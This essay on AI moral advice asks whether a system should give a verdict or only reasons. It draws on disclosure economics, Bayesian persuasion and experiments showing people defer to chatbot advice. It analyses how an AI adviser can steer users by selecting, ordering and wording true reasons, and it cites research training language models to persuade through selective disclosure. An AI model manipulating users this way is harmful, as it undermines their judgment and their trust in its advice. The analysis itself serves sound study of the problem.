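So the same sentence can involve more or less deference depending on the hearer. Boyd compares someone who learns the year the painter Frida Kahlo died, but knows nothing else about her, with a devoted fan who hears that someone has found a lost painting. The fan learns more because of what she already knows about Kahlo. This has limits, since what Sarah understands about hitting her sister helps her see why she shouldn't hit her brother, but not why she shouldn't lie to him.

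One could object that people with this much understanding don't need the verdict. The point about fines might have been enough for the council that already worried about its independence. The account shows that a verdict is compatible with understanding, but not that it contributes to understanding.

### What a conclusion adds to a list

The informational argument is that a verdict shows how an adviser weighs the reasons, which a list of them doesn't. Sliwa quotes Eric Wiland's remark that moral testimony in everyday life tends to be about which of several relevant features "wins out". The council already knows that illness matters, but it needs to know whether the patients' journey outweighs the risk of depending on the firm. Two advisers who disagree about that could write identical lists, so the council couldn't work out either adviser's view from the list alone.

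If an adviser gives the weight of every reason instead of a verdict, and there are only two options, anyone can work out which option the adviser favors. To withhold its verdict, the adviser has to withhold some of its weighing too.

An adviser may not be able to list everything that went into weighing the reasons. An experienced doctor may recognise that a shadow on an X-ray is harmless before she can say why. If moral skill is similar, a good adviser's verdict can reflect experience that the adviser's stated reasons leave out. A verdict alone also leaves out information, since "accept" could mean that the case was overwhelming or nearly even. The informational argument therefore favours giving the verdict with its reasons and some indication of how close the decision was.

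The openness argument is that a verdict makes bias easier to detect. Suppose training has made the system too favourable to business donors, so that it leans towards accepting their donations. If it writes "on balance, accept", a suspicious councillor knows to look for reasons to refuse that it has omitted or played down. If it only lists reasons, with the same lean, she has to notice the lean before she can allow for it. A journalist could also test for bias by asking the system about fifty imaginary towns, changing only the donor's industry, and counting how often it recommends accepting. With lists, she would have to judge the slant of each one.

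This argument assumes that AI systems have leans to disclose, and there is evidence that they do. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) asked models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families what they would do in established moral dilemmas, and let them answer in their own words. Two other AI models classified the answers, and both found a commitment to one course of action in 97.5 percent of 23,035 responses. The prompts asked for a decision, so the figure doesn't prove that the same preferences would shape a list of reasons meant to be neutral, but it does suggest that a model that gives no verdict could usually have given one. These findings don't show whether readers use a stated lean to correct for bias or just go along with it.

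### How reliable AI verdicts are

Enoch's second premise requires the adviser to be right more often than the person asking. Hard moral questions have no agreed answers, so researchers have measured things that might correlate with being right.

In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) tested whether people find AI moral advice good. They had GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, answer 20 letters from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's New York Times column, in Appiah's style. An expert panel of academics and clergy, a group of MBA students and a group of online participants then judged the replies without knowing who had written them. Their ratings showed no significant difference in usefulness between GPT-4's replies and Appiah's. When they had to choose between the two, they picked GPT-4's reply 57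 percent of the time. The preference was clearest among the online participants, at 59.6 percent. The experts chose GPT-4's reply 55.5 percent of the time, but so few of them took part that this could be chance.

A second experiment with 642 people found that many distrust AI moral advice until they read it. Asked in advance whom they would rather consult, participants chose the AI for 27.4 percent of the dilemmas. Other participants read both replies and judged the AI's more useful 46.8 percent of the time when they knew who had written each, and 53.7 percent when they didn't. The change in the question may explain part of the rise. Both advisers wrote full replies, so the study compares sources of advice and doesn't test verdicts against reasons. In four of the dilemmas, though, people favoured the AI less after reading the advice. Appiah had given clear directions in those four, while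 GPT-4 had been more abstract, but the dilemmas were also less emotional than the rest, so directness may not be the explanation.

Useful advice can still be wrong. In Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?*, Terwiesch recalls that Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average". Either explanation would make the study weaker evidence that the AI's advice is reliable. Persuasive writing can make bad advice look good, and a culture's average opinion is a good guide only where the culture is roughly right. An average could still help someone like Susan, whose difficulty is loyalty to her friends.

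Another measure is whether a model gives the same verdict when only the form of the question changes. Suppose the council asks whether the system approves of taking the money, then whether it opposes doing so, and gets "no" both times. The contradiction could come from a bias towards the word "no", or towards whichever answer the prompt printed last. Huang varied these features separately in 1.35 million trials on ten models, and also replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. This separated the effects of wording and position from each model's stance (its underlying view of the dilemma), which Huang estimated from rating scales.

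Every configuration Huang tested had at least one such bias. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible pull, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had a pull of 0.70 towards "no" and 0.21 towards the last answer printed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, looked almost unbiased when Huang only compared "approve" with "oppose" questions, but it had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative answer, whatever label stood for it. Reasoning greatly reduced Claude's bias and roughly halved GPT-5.6-Luna's.

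The biases were largest where a model was close to undecided and disappeared where it had a firm view. This is a problem for advice because people mostly ask about close cases. Letting models answer in their own words seems to be a simple remedy. When they did, the two classifying models agreed on 99.3 percent of the answers they both scored, and the decisions matched the models' ratings well. A council should therefore ask "What should we do?" rather than request a yes or no. This would give it the model's settled view, which could still be mistaken.

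A study from Google DeepMind shows how far apart consistency and correctness can be. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, trained a small language model to argue better about moral dilemmas taken from four nineteenth-century novels. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs for quality, and received a reward for the winners. Its judgments of quality agreed well with people's. The researchers then tested it on questions it hadn't trained on:

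| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places (ambiguous dilemmas) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever side of a conflict was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Identified the moral of a fable correctly | 56.5% | 53.4% |

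The trained model was more decisive and consistent, but no better at judging. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts accepts the premises in the prompt because that is the easiest way to reach one. They tested one small model, so larger ones may behave differently, although two variations on the training produced the same pattern. The result is also a reason for caution about reasons-only advice, since a model that had learned to write better arguments still judged no better.

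An AI's tendency to side with the narrator makes its verdict less useful as a check. If the council describes the offer as a bribe and the firm describes it as an apology, the AI may agree with both. The council would then mistake its own opinion, repeated by the AI, for independent confirmation.

Enoch's example suggests a better test. The council could write down its own view and the system's verdict before each decision, then look back a year later without consulting the system. If the council usually found that the system had been right when they disagreed, it would have the kind of evidence Enoch has about his colleague. These three studies show that people can find AI advice as useful as an expert's, and that careful questioning can get a stable answer from a model, but not that the answer is right more often than the asker's own.

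### Being right and understanding why

Even if an adviser passed that test, pessimists would reply that its reliability doesn't give people understanding. A council that followed a perfectly reliable bare verdict would vote correctly, but it couldn't explain the vote to a resident or work out what to do about the brewery's sports hall. Hills counts both abilities as part of understanding. Enoch partly agrees. In a passage Sliwa quotes, he says there seems to be something "objectionably cold" about a moral judgment that rests only on deference to an expert. Sliwa doubts that verdicts can remove this coldness, because knowing what one has most reason to do doesn't settle what it is fitting to feel. Hearing that his friend had stolen from him helped Max understand why he was upset, whereas the verdict "Talk to your tutor" wouldn't have.

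Withholding verdicts isn't necessarily better, even though the reply is right about what they lack. A council that has no idea what to do doesn't yet understand the matter, so a correct verdict doesn't take away any understanding. The choice depends on how much it matters to have the right answer now and how much it matters to understand why it is right.

Being right matters most when a mistake would harm other people and there is little time. Gillian should use the expert's device if she has good evidence that it is reliable, because the stranger's life is worth more than her practice at moral reasoning. High stakes don't justify following a verdict without such evidence, since they also make a bad verdict more harmful.

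Understanding matters most when doing something because you were told to would undermine it. Someone deciding whether to forgive her brother needs to understand what he did and what it meant to her. If she forgave him because a chatbot told her to, he might reasonably feel that she hadn't really forgiven him. Understanding also matters more when similar choices will recur. Enoch's duty to reduce the risk of wrongdoing applies to future decisions too, so a council that expects more offers from polluters has reason to learn how to judge them.

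In the clinic case, the adviser should give both a verdict and reasons. A wrong decision would harm patients, and the council must defend its vote in public. The council has a month to decide, which gives it time to form its own view, hear the adviser's verdict and reasons, and find out why if the two disagree.

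## The case that giving reasons only moves the influence

An adviser that leaves out its verdict still has to choose which reasons to give and how to present them. According to the third position, these choices can convey the adviser's leaning about as well as a verdict would, even if every sentence is true. This can happen without anyone intending it. A system whose training made it favour clinics may write about the patients first and at greatest length, even when instructed to be neutral.

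### How a list of reasons can lean

The simplest way to influence someone by giving reasons is to choose which reasons to give. A reply can leave out the firm's reputation without saying anything false, and a councillor who hadn't thought of that point would see nothing to disagree with.

The adviser can also split the reasons on one side more finely than those on the other. For example, the single reason "sick people would no longer travel an hour to see a doctor" could be given as three that make much the same point: patients would get treatment sooner, parents would miss less work, and fewer people would skip appointments. If each side started with three reasons, a councillor who counted them would now find five out of eight in favour of accepting.

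The order of reasons matters even within a sentence, because whatever comes after "but" tends to sound more important. For example, "The clinic would help the sick, but it would flatter the firm" has the same content as "The clinic would flatter the firm, but it would help the sick."

Length can have a similar effect. The reply might describe a diabetic who misses appointments because the bus doesn't run on Fridays, and then say only that accepting "sets a precedent". The councillor can picture the diabetic, but she has to work out what the precedent would be and why it would be bad.

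Wording can settle part of the question in advance. Calling the money "compensation" implies that the firm owes it and the town needs no excuse for taking it, while calling it a "gift" implies that the town should thank the firm. The reply can also describe the people who object as "some residents" or as "people the firm made ill".

Finally, the adviser chooses which objections to answer. It might write that the victims object, "although nobody would have to use the clinic", but leave the point about the journey unanswered, when it could have said that a weekly minibus would help too. Both reasons appear, but only the victims' objection is weakened. The kind of answer also matters. In a survey reported in *Debates and Decisions*, people chose the most persuasive counterargument to an opponent's example. When the example was Amsterdam, 78 percent of the 62 respondents chose Brussels, apparently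 because the two cities are alike. If people want an answer to resemble the point it answers, then listing a weighty reason on the other side isn't enough to answer an objection. An adviser could give matching answers to the objections on one side only, and the list would still look complete.

### The clinic in numbers

Suppose that six considerations bear on the clinic, that their weights simply add up, and that these are the correct weights:

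| Consideration | Weight | On the adviser's list? |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic would treat sick people in the town | +3 | Yes |
| No other donor has come forward | +2 | Yes |
| Accepting does no new harm | +2 | No |
| The gift would clean the firm's reputation | −4 | No |
| The firm's victims object | −3 | Yes |
| Accepting sets a precedent | −1 | Yes |

All six reasons add up to −1, so the town should refuse. The four the adviser listed add up to +1, so a councillor who weighs them perfectly will vote to accept. Yet all four are true, each side has two, and one of the reasons the adviser left out supports the side it leans towards.

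The councillor has probability q of thinking of the missing reputation objection herself. If she does, the total falls to −3 and she refuses. If she also thinks of the point about no new harm, the total is −1 and she still refuses. Without the reputation objection, she accepts whether or not she thinks of the point about no new harm. So the chance that the list has changed her conclusion is 1 − q.

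An adviser could therefore steer people by choosing which list to give. If it leaned towards refusing, it could list all six considerations, and everyone would refuse. After the four-item list, a share 1 − q would accept. The choice of list would therefore change the refusal rate by 10 percentage points if q is 0.9, and by 70 points if q is 0.3.

An omission therefore steers people most when the missing reason carries a lot of weight and is easy to overlook. Leaving out only the victims' objection would also make the total positive, at +2, but it would hardly steer anyone in a town where the victims come to council meetings. The case also has to be close. If the clinic had a weight of +6, the full total would be +2, and leaving out the reputation point wouldn't change the answer.

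Discussion makes a group less likely to miss a point. Suppose seven councillors read the list, each has a 0.3 chance of thinking of the reputation point, and one mention is enough to convince the rest. The chance that nobody raises it is 0.7⁷, or about 8 percent. But this figure holds only if they overlook it independently, which is doubtful when all seven have read the same list.

Thinking of missing reasons doesn't correct how the reasons are weighted. If the reply lists all six considerations but describes the patients so vividly that the clinic feels like +5, the total becomes +1 and the councillor accepts. She has no missing reason to supply, so a high q doesn't protect her.

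### Readers who assume the worst

Economists have studied selective disclosure, mostly by sellers, since the early 1980s, and some of the earliest results were reassuring. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with a box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and can't lie about it, but can stay silent or be vague. Buyers who hear "at least six" should conclude there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If the seller says nothing, they should conclude the box is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that fits what they have heard, the seller does best to reveal the exact number.

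In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith applies the same reasoning to students' grades. Suppose grade averages run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0, and only students with at least 3.8 reveal theirs. Employers will assume that a silent student has about 2.9, the average of the silent group, so students above 2.9 would rather reveal their grades. Once they do, the average among the silent falls to 2.45, and students above 2.45 reveal theirs too. This continues until employers can infer the grades of anyone who stays silent.

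Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman who may conceal some of his data about a product but not misreport any. If the buyer can detect that something is missing, the salesman's best strategy is to conceal nothing that matters to the purchase. A council that knew there were six considerations and that the adviser wanted it to accept could avoid being misled by the four-item list, because it would assume the worst about the two left out.

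Moral advice rarely meets the conditions for this. The council would have to know which reasons the adviser could have given, and nobody knows how many considerations bear on a clinic. Unlike a box with a known capacity, a list of moral reasons has no fixed length, so a councillor can't tell whether one is missing.

She would also have to know which way the adviser leans. Buyers know that a seller wants a higher price, but a councillor who has read a list with two points on each side may not know whether to suspect the adviser of omitting a reason to accept or a reason to refuse. Mezzetti (2020) shows that when the direction of an expert's bias is uncertain, some experts can get exactly the decision they want using only verifiable facts. They benefit from being "poker faced" and from the decision maker's unfamiliarity with the problem. An adviser that withholds its verdict is deliberately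 poker-faced, so this result gives some theoretical support to the openness argument for verdicts.

Grossman's result also needs statements that are easy to make and verify. A buyer can weigh a diamond, but nobody can easily verify that someone is the "best" ulcer doctor. Likewise, the council can time the journey to the doctor, but it cannot measure whether a firm's improved reputation counts for −4 or −1. Some information also takes too long to convey. Grossman's doctor might need to give patients four years of medical training before they could appreciate his research on ulcers.

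Milgrom showed that when a buyer can take in only a limited number of items, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. The buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. He still knows less than he would with full disclosure, even though he isn't naive. Most people want short answers from a chatbot, so a council has no reason to be suspicious when one lists only four points.

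Finally, Grossman's buyers are all alike and agree on what would be bad news, but councillors may not. One might not want the firm to improve its reputation, while another thinks a firm with a good name to protect will pollute less. If they disagree about which way an unmentioned consideration would count, they can't agree on the worst explanation for its absence.

### Silence that may be innocent

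Assuming the worst makes sense only if the adviser had the information it left out. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers would withhold information whose release wouldn't affect their firm's future earnings. In the model Smith derives from this work, the manager may have no information, and has no way to prove that.

In the grades example, suppose one student in five has lost her transcript and can't prove her average. Employers can't distinguish her from a student hiding a low average. Smith's equation then gives a cut-off of about 2.62. Students who have their transcripts reveal their averages only if they are above the cut-off, and employers treat every silent student as a 2.62. This helps a student with a 2.1 and hurts the student who lost her transcript, whose average is more likely to be around 3.0. If half the students had lost their transcripts,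 the cut-off would rise to about 2.83, and more students could hide low averages by staying silent.

An AI system that doesn't mention the firm's reputation may favor one side, may have kept its answer short, or may have overlooked the point. The council can't tell which, so it shouldn't infer much from the omission. Omissions by more capable systems might be more informative, because those systems are less likely to miss something obvious.

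These models may exaggerate how much people hide. Smith notes that real managers disclose bad news more often than the models can explain, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for being forthcoming. Companies that sell AI systems also have reason to avoid a reputation for slanted advice, but that only discourages slants that someone can detect.

### True arguments on both sides

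The sellers and managers in these models disclose good news about one thing. *Strategic Argumentation* (Dziuda, 2006) comes closer to reasons-only advice. An expert knows a set of true arguments, some for an option called Left and some for Right, and the decision maker doesn't know how many there are. An honest expert reveals them all, while a persuader wants the decision maker to choose Right whatever the arguments are.

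The persuader reveals every argument for Right but also some for Left. An honest expert would very rarely find that all the arguments favored one side, so a one-sided list would expose the persuader. Advertisers also disclose some of their products' weaknesses. Dziuda mentions an advertisement for the database program dBase IV that admitted it cost more than its competitors and handled errors less well.

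A rational decision maker responds by ignoring the arguments for Left, unless there are so many that only an honest expert would have revealed them. She cannot infer from the arguments for Left that she sees how many the expert has hidden, so she relies on the number of arguments for Right. This partly protects her, but she still sometimes chooses Right when Left is better. When there are few arguments of any kind, she may also reject Right even though it is better and both kinds of expert would want her to choose it.

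So objections in a list are weak evidence that the list is fair. Dziuda also finds that the persuader exaggerates more when the decision maker expects honesty, which is a concern for any adviser with a reputation for neutrality. Knowing the subject helps the decision maker, because she can better judge how many arguments to expect.

Dziuda's arguments all count equally, which limits what the persuader can do. Real reasons differ in weight, so the adviser in the clinic example could drop the heaviest objection, keep two lighter ones, and leave the count even. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) describes a similar strategy for a sender who has data. The sender makes a possibly inflated claim, then discloses a large enough set of data that looks as honest data would if the claim were true. An adviser could likewise give the list of reasons you would expect if accepting were narrowly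 right, including two respectable objections.

### A prosecutor who reports everything

An adviser required to disclose everything it finds can still influence a perfectly rational listener by choosing what to investigate, as Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion*.

In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without any evidence, she acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. If the prosecutor ran an investigation that always uncovered the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants out of 100.

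The prosecutor can do better with a less informative investigation. It gives one of two results, "looks guilty" or "innocent". All guilty defendants get "looks guilty", and so do three-sevenths of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, that makes 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people who look guilty. The other 40 innocent people get "innocent". When the judge sees "looks guilty", she applies Bayes' rule:

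probability of guilt = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

This is just enough to convict, so she convicts 60 defendants out of 100. No investigation could produce more convictions, because at least half of the people she convicts must be guilty and only 30 defendants are.

The judge knows that 70 percent of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. Bayes' rule requires only that her beliefs be right on average, and they are. She puts the probability of guilt at 0.5 in 60 percent of cases and at zero in the other 40 percent, which averages to 0.3. The prosecutor gains because the judge switches from acquitting to convicting at a single probability. He loses nothing by clearing a defendant completely, since the judge would have acquitted that person anyway.

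The prosecutor's evidence doesn't make the judge right more often. If she acquitted everyone, she would judge 70 defendants correctly. With the evidence, she correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones, which is also 70. A higher standard of proof would protect her better than suspicion of the prosecutor's motives. If she convicted only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.9, even the investigation best designed to win convictions would produce only about 33, because the 30 guilty people would have to make up at least 90 percent of those convicted.

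An adviser could influence the council in a similar way even if it reported everything it found. It might look up travel times and waiting lists but not the firm's pollution record since its last fine.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a sender can get any result with a plain recommendation that it can get with evidence. The prosecutor could replace "looks guilty" with "convict", and the judge would convict the same 60 people, provided she knew the rule behind the recommendation. So replacing a verdict with evidence need not reduce an adviser's influence over a rational listener who knows how the adviser works. This is probably the best theoretical support for the third position.

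It depends on the prosecutor committing to the investigation in advance and reporting the result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow think this is realistic when someone sets a policy beforehand, such as a school deciding how finely to grade. AI advice is similar in one respect, because training largely determines how a system will respond before anyone asks it about a clinic. But unlike the judge, who knows how the investigation works, the council doesn't know what the training did. The prosecutor also knows exactly how much evidence the judge needs, while seven councillors may need different amounts.

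A sender who can't commit can't do better. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the sender's gain in their model is an upper limit on the gain from other kinds of communication with the same rational listener, so 60 convictions is the most anyone could get from this judge. Real people don't always apply Bayes' rule, so an adviser might move them further.

Some evidence suggests that AI systems can learn to persuade by choosing what to reveal. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) used the prosecutor model to design tests in which one language model tried to change another's stance on a controversial claim. Stronger models such as DeepSeek-R1 were more persuasive, and a small Llama model improved greatly with reinforcement learning. People only judged whether the listening model's changes of mind were reasonable, so the study can't show how far a town council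 would move.

### Recommendations with nothing behind them

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies an adviser that offers no evidence and hasn't committed to a rule for what it will say. Economists call this cheap talk because the message itself has no direct effect on the adviser's payoff. If the adviser and the listener want somewhat different things, the adviser in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

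Suppose the council has decided to accept and wants to know how many years, from 0 to 20, the firm's name should stay on the building, with every answer equally likely beforehand. The adviser knows the right answer but always wants two years more than that. Lecture notes on cheap talk from MIT OpenCourseWare describe this kind of set-up, with each side's loss growing as the square of the distance from its ideal. The council can't take exact figures at face value, because if it did, the adviser would add two years to each of them.

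But the adviser can truthfully say "short", meaning less than 6 years, or "long", meaning 6 or more. The council then picks the middle of the range, which is 3 years for "short" and 13 for "long". When the right answer is exactly 6, the adviser would like 8, which is equally far from 3 and 13. Below 6 it prefers the outcome of "short", and above 6 it prefers the outcome of "long", so it has no reason to mislead. With a bias of b years, the boundary between "short" and "long" is 10 − 2b. The boundary falls to zero when the bias is 5 years, and with a bias of 5 years or more, the council learns nothing from what the adviser says.

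An adviser that wants the town to accept the money whatever the facts are can't influence the council even by saying "accept". If saying it made acceptance more likely, the adviser would always say it, and a council that knew this would ignore it.

A careful listener who knows about the bias may therefore disregard bare verdicts almost entirely but still be swayed by well-chosen true reasons. Switching from verdicts to reasons would then increase the adviser's influence over her. The same switch could reduce the adviser's influence over a trusting listener. She would have followed "accept" without question, but a list of reasons gives her a chance to remember the firm's reputation.

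AI advisers fit these models imperfectly. The prosecutor and the salesman pursue a goal, whereas a chatbot may lean one way because of an accident of training. But omissions that aren't strategic are no easier for the council to spot.

### Checking the reasons and adding to them

The main reply to the third position is that people can check reasons and add to them. If the system writes that patients travel an hour, a councillor can look at the bus timetable. If it writes that no other donor has come forward, she can call a charity. She can also decide that the victims' objection deserves −5 rather than −3, which lowers the total of the four-item list to −1 and leads her to refuse. If the system writes only "accept", she has no reasons to check or reweigh.

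She can also ask a chatbot follow-up questions, such as "What would someone on the other side say?", which she can't do with a printed leaflet. Consulting rival advisers may work even better. Dziuda cites a result by Milgrom and Roberts that two experts with exactly opposed preferences will together reveal everything. The council could ask one system for the best case for accepting and another for the best case for refusing. The second answer would almost certainly mention the firm's reputation, which would raise q to nearly 1 without relying on any councillor's imagination. This works less well if the two systems learned from similar material and overlook the same things.

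The reply is good, but it covers less than it seems to. Checking exposes false reasons, but the four-item list has none, so a councillor could spend a week verifying it and become more confident in the wrong answer. Adding to the list depends on q, and a tidy list with two points on each side might lower q by making the question look finished. Experiments on selected arguments can test this. Reweighing the reasons helps only if she doesn't also defer to the AI about the weights. She also has to want to do this work, and people who ask a chatbot for advice are often trying to save effort.

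### A strong claim and a weak claim

The weak claim is that reasons-only advice still steers people to some extent. The strong claim is that it steers them as much as a verdict would, so leaving out the verdict only moves the influence to the reasons.

The weak claim is very hard to deny. In the clinic example, it is true whenever q is less than 1, and can be true even when q equals 1, because order, length and wording can also influence councillors. For the strong claim, suppose that a share d of councillors would follow a bare verdict in either direction, and that the rest would reach the right answer by themselves. The steering effect of a verdict is then d, and that of the four-item list is 1 − q, so the strong claim holds only if 1 − q is at least as large as d.

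In the footbridge experiment by Krügel and colleagues, a verdict without an argument steered people by 59 points. If verdicts worked as well on the clinic, the list would steer councillors less than a verdict as long as more than 41 percent of them thought of the firm's reputation unaided. That seems likely, because the firm's name is going over the door. Councillors are less likely to think of a more obscure consideration, such as the possibility that accepting would weaken a later claim for damages.

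An adviser can give either verdict in any case, but it also can't always make either option look best by selecting true reasons. If the clinic's benefits had a weight of +10 because it would save many lives, the full total would be +6. The adviser could then make refusal look right only by leaving out those benefits, which nobody on the council would forget.

So the strong claim is probably false as a general rule, although it may hold for close questions on unfamiliar subjects. A list of reasons steers the listener as much as a recommendation does in the prosecutor's case, more when she knows the adviser is biased, and less when she is trusting but well informed. Only experiments can show which of these situations is typical.

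Even if a list of reasons steers people less than a verdict does, its hidden bias may be harder to correct for, according to the openness argument. A designer who prefers reasons-only advice because it steers people less therefore also needs to give them a way to find out which side it favors.

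## Whether people follow the verdict or the reasons behind it

If an adviser tells the council to accept the money and then explains why, the council may weigh the explanation or may stop thinking once it hears the verdict. The argument that verdicts displace thought depends on which usually happens. Researchers can partly test this by giving one group a bare verdict and another the same verdict with reasons. If the reasons persuade people, the second group should move further toward the verdict. Three research teams have made this comparison with AI advice on moral dilemmas. Two detected no benefit from adding reasons, and the third found a large one.

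### The footbridge with and without an argument

Krügel and colleagues ran their footbridge experiment in May 2023 and published it in 2026 as *Justification optional*. They expected arguments to matter because a chatbot has no obvious moral authority, so its ability to argue seemed a likely reason people follow it.

Before judging whether to push the stranger, each participant read a question to ChatGPT and its answer. The researchers had collected the answers in December 2022, when ChatGPT would argue for either side depending on how they phrased the question. They picked one answer in favour of sacrificing one life to save five and one against, each with a single sentence of clear advice and several sentences arguing for it. They also made a bare version of each answer by deleting the argument and keeping the advice word for word. They told some participants that the advice came from ChatGPT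 and others that it came from a moral adviser. The combinations of side, version and stated source made eight groups, with 1,269 people in all. The table gives the share of each group who judged it right to push the stranger.

| Source and form of the advice | After advice for the sacrifice | After advice against it | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
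| Moral adviser, verdict only | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

Deleting the argument did not reduce steering for either source. For ChatGPT, steering was 11 points higher without it, but with about 160 people in each group, that gap could easily be chance. A rough calculation from these percentages suggests that arguments lowered steering by 6 or 7 points on average across the two sources, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Arguments are therefore unlikely to have raised steering by more than about 3 points.

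*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023), the published version of *The moral authority of ChatGPT*, had also found high steering figures. It gave all participants advice with arguments. In the footbridge dilemma, steering was 55 points when the advice appeared to come from a moral adviser (72 percent minus 17) and 38 when it appeared to come from ChatGPT (63 minus 25).

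Both experiments probably overstate how much advice would influence everyone who sees it. The researchers kept only people who could afterwards say who had advised them and what the advice was. In the earlier experiment, that left 767 of 1,851 participants. People who didn't register the advice can't have followed it, so excluding them raises the measured influence. This matters less for the comparison between advice with and without reasons, because the same rule applied to both.

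### Advice as a way out of a dilemma

Participants noticed the arguments, since they rated advice as more plausible when it came with one, but they were no more likely to follow it. On a scale from 0 to 6, the average plausibility of ChatGPT's advice was 3.95 with an argument and 3.29 without. For the moral adviser's advice, the averages were 3.76 and 3.12.

Krügel and colleagues suggest that people use advice to escape from a dilemma. Choosing between two terrible outcomes on the footbridge is distressing, and a recommendation offers relief, whatever it recommends and whoever makes it. On this account, people follow the recommendation and only then look for a justification, so the arguments come too late to affect their judgment. Krügel and colleagues are more cautious in the published version than in the preprint, and say only that advice might offer an easy way out.

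The researchers' evidence for the second step, justification after the fact, comes from the people who followed the advice. When the advice included an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated its plausibility at 4.31, while those who thought the same words came from a moral adviser rated it at 3.79. These participants also rated ChatGPT's moral authority lower than the moral adviser's, at 2.79 against 3.19. The researchers infer that people who couldn't appeal to the source's authority compensated by finding the text more plausible.

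A simpler explanation is that someone who doubts that ChatGPT has any moral authority may follow its advice only if she already finds the text plausible, so its followers would be people who liked the text more to begin with. The ratings fit this explanation somewhat better, since the gap between the two sources shrank from 0.5 points among those who followed the advice to about 0.2 when participants who rejected it were included.

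*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a dissertation reporting four studies of human and AI moral advice, provides some support for the first step, escape. Wolff also concludes that people use advice to save effort. In one study, participants received advice from both a human and an AI at once. When the two agreed, people mostly did what they recommended. When they disagreed, people went by the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed. This is roughly what the escape account predicts, since two opposite recommendations leave the person with the same choice as before. It also suggests that people can use the content of advice when the verdicts don't settle the matter.

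But distress can't be the only explanation if people also follow verdicts given without reasons on questions that hardly distress them. Landes and colleagues tested such questions.

### Good reasons, no reasons and absurd reasons

In one of Landes and colleagues' dilemmas, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. In their first study, 189 people in Britain read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice for either the selfish or the generous option. GPT-4o had written all the advice, but some participants thought the author was a philosopher with a PhD. Participants' answers, given on a 100-point slider, differed by about 13 points depending on which option the advice favored. The supposed author made no significant difference to their answers, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

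The second study tested whether an adviser's record matters. Its 490 participants judged a dilemma, then chatted with a system called AdviceAI, which the researchers had instructed to be either helpful or useless. When asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended interpretive dance and three kinds of potted plant. Participants then read AdviceAI's advice on the original dilemma, which was sensible in every case, and judged it again. Steering was about 24 points on the slider after helpful conversations and 29 after useless ones, not a significant difference. The sensible advice also raised participants' ratings of the useless version's quality, from −33 after the early exchanges to about 0 by the end, on a scale from −50 to 50.

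So people seemed to be reacting to the advice in front of them and not to the adviser. That still left open whether they were reacting to the recommendation or to the reasons, which was the question for the third study. All 663 participants chatted with the helpful version of AdviceAI, and all of them then received a recommendation to take the selfish option. It came in three forms:

- With good reasons. For the laptop, these were that the extra $100 could pay for education or new equipment, and that the uncle would probably understand.
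- With no reasons. A neutral retelling of the dilemma followed the recommendation, so that the text was as long as in the other versions.
- With absurd reasons. Laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, for example, and fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

The recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards the selfish option. Good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved them about 7 points in the opposite direction, so those participants ended up more generous than they started.

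Landes and colleagues conclude that people check advice briefly for obvious errors and defer to it if they find none. The researchers compare this with how people often check AI-written code just enough to see that it is worth trying. An obviously wrong reason, such as one about sentient laptops, stops people from deferring. Participants' own reports don't reliably show how much the reasons influenced them. Those who got good reasons were more likely than those who got none to say that the reasons had made them rethink, but their answers had not shifted detectably more.

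This is the most careful of the three experiments, but it doesn't show that good reasons had no effect. The good-reasons and no-reasons groups together moved 8.4 points on average. If the no-reasons group moved 7 points, the good-reasons group must have moved about 10. That 3-point difference has a margin of error of about 4 points, so good reasons may have added nothing, or as much as 7 points, which would equal the effect of the recommendation alone.

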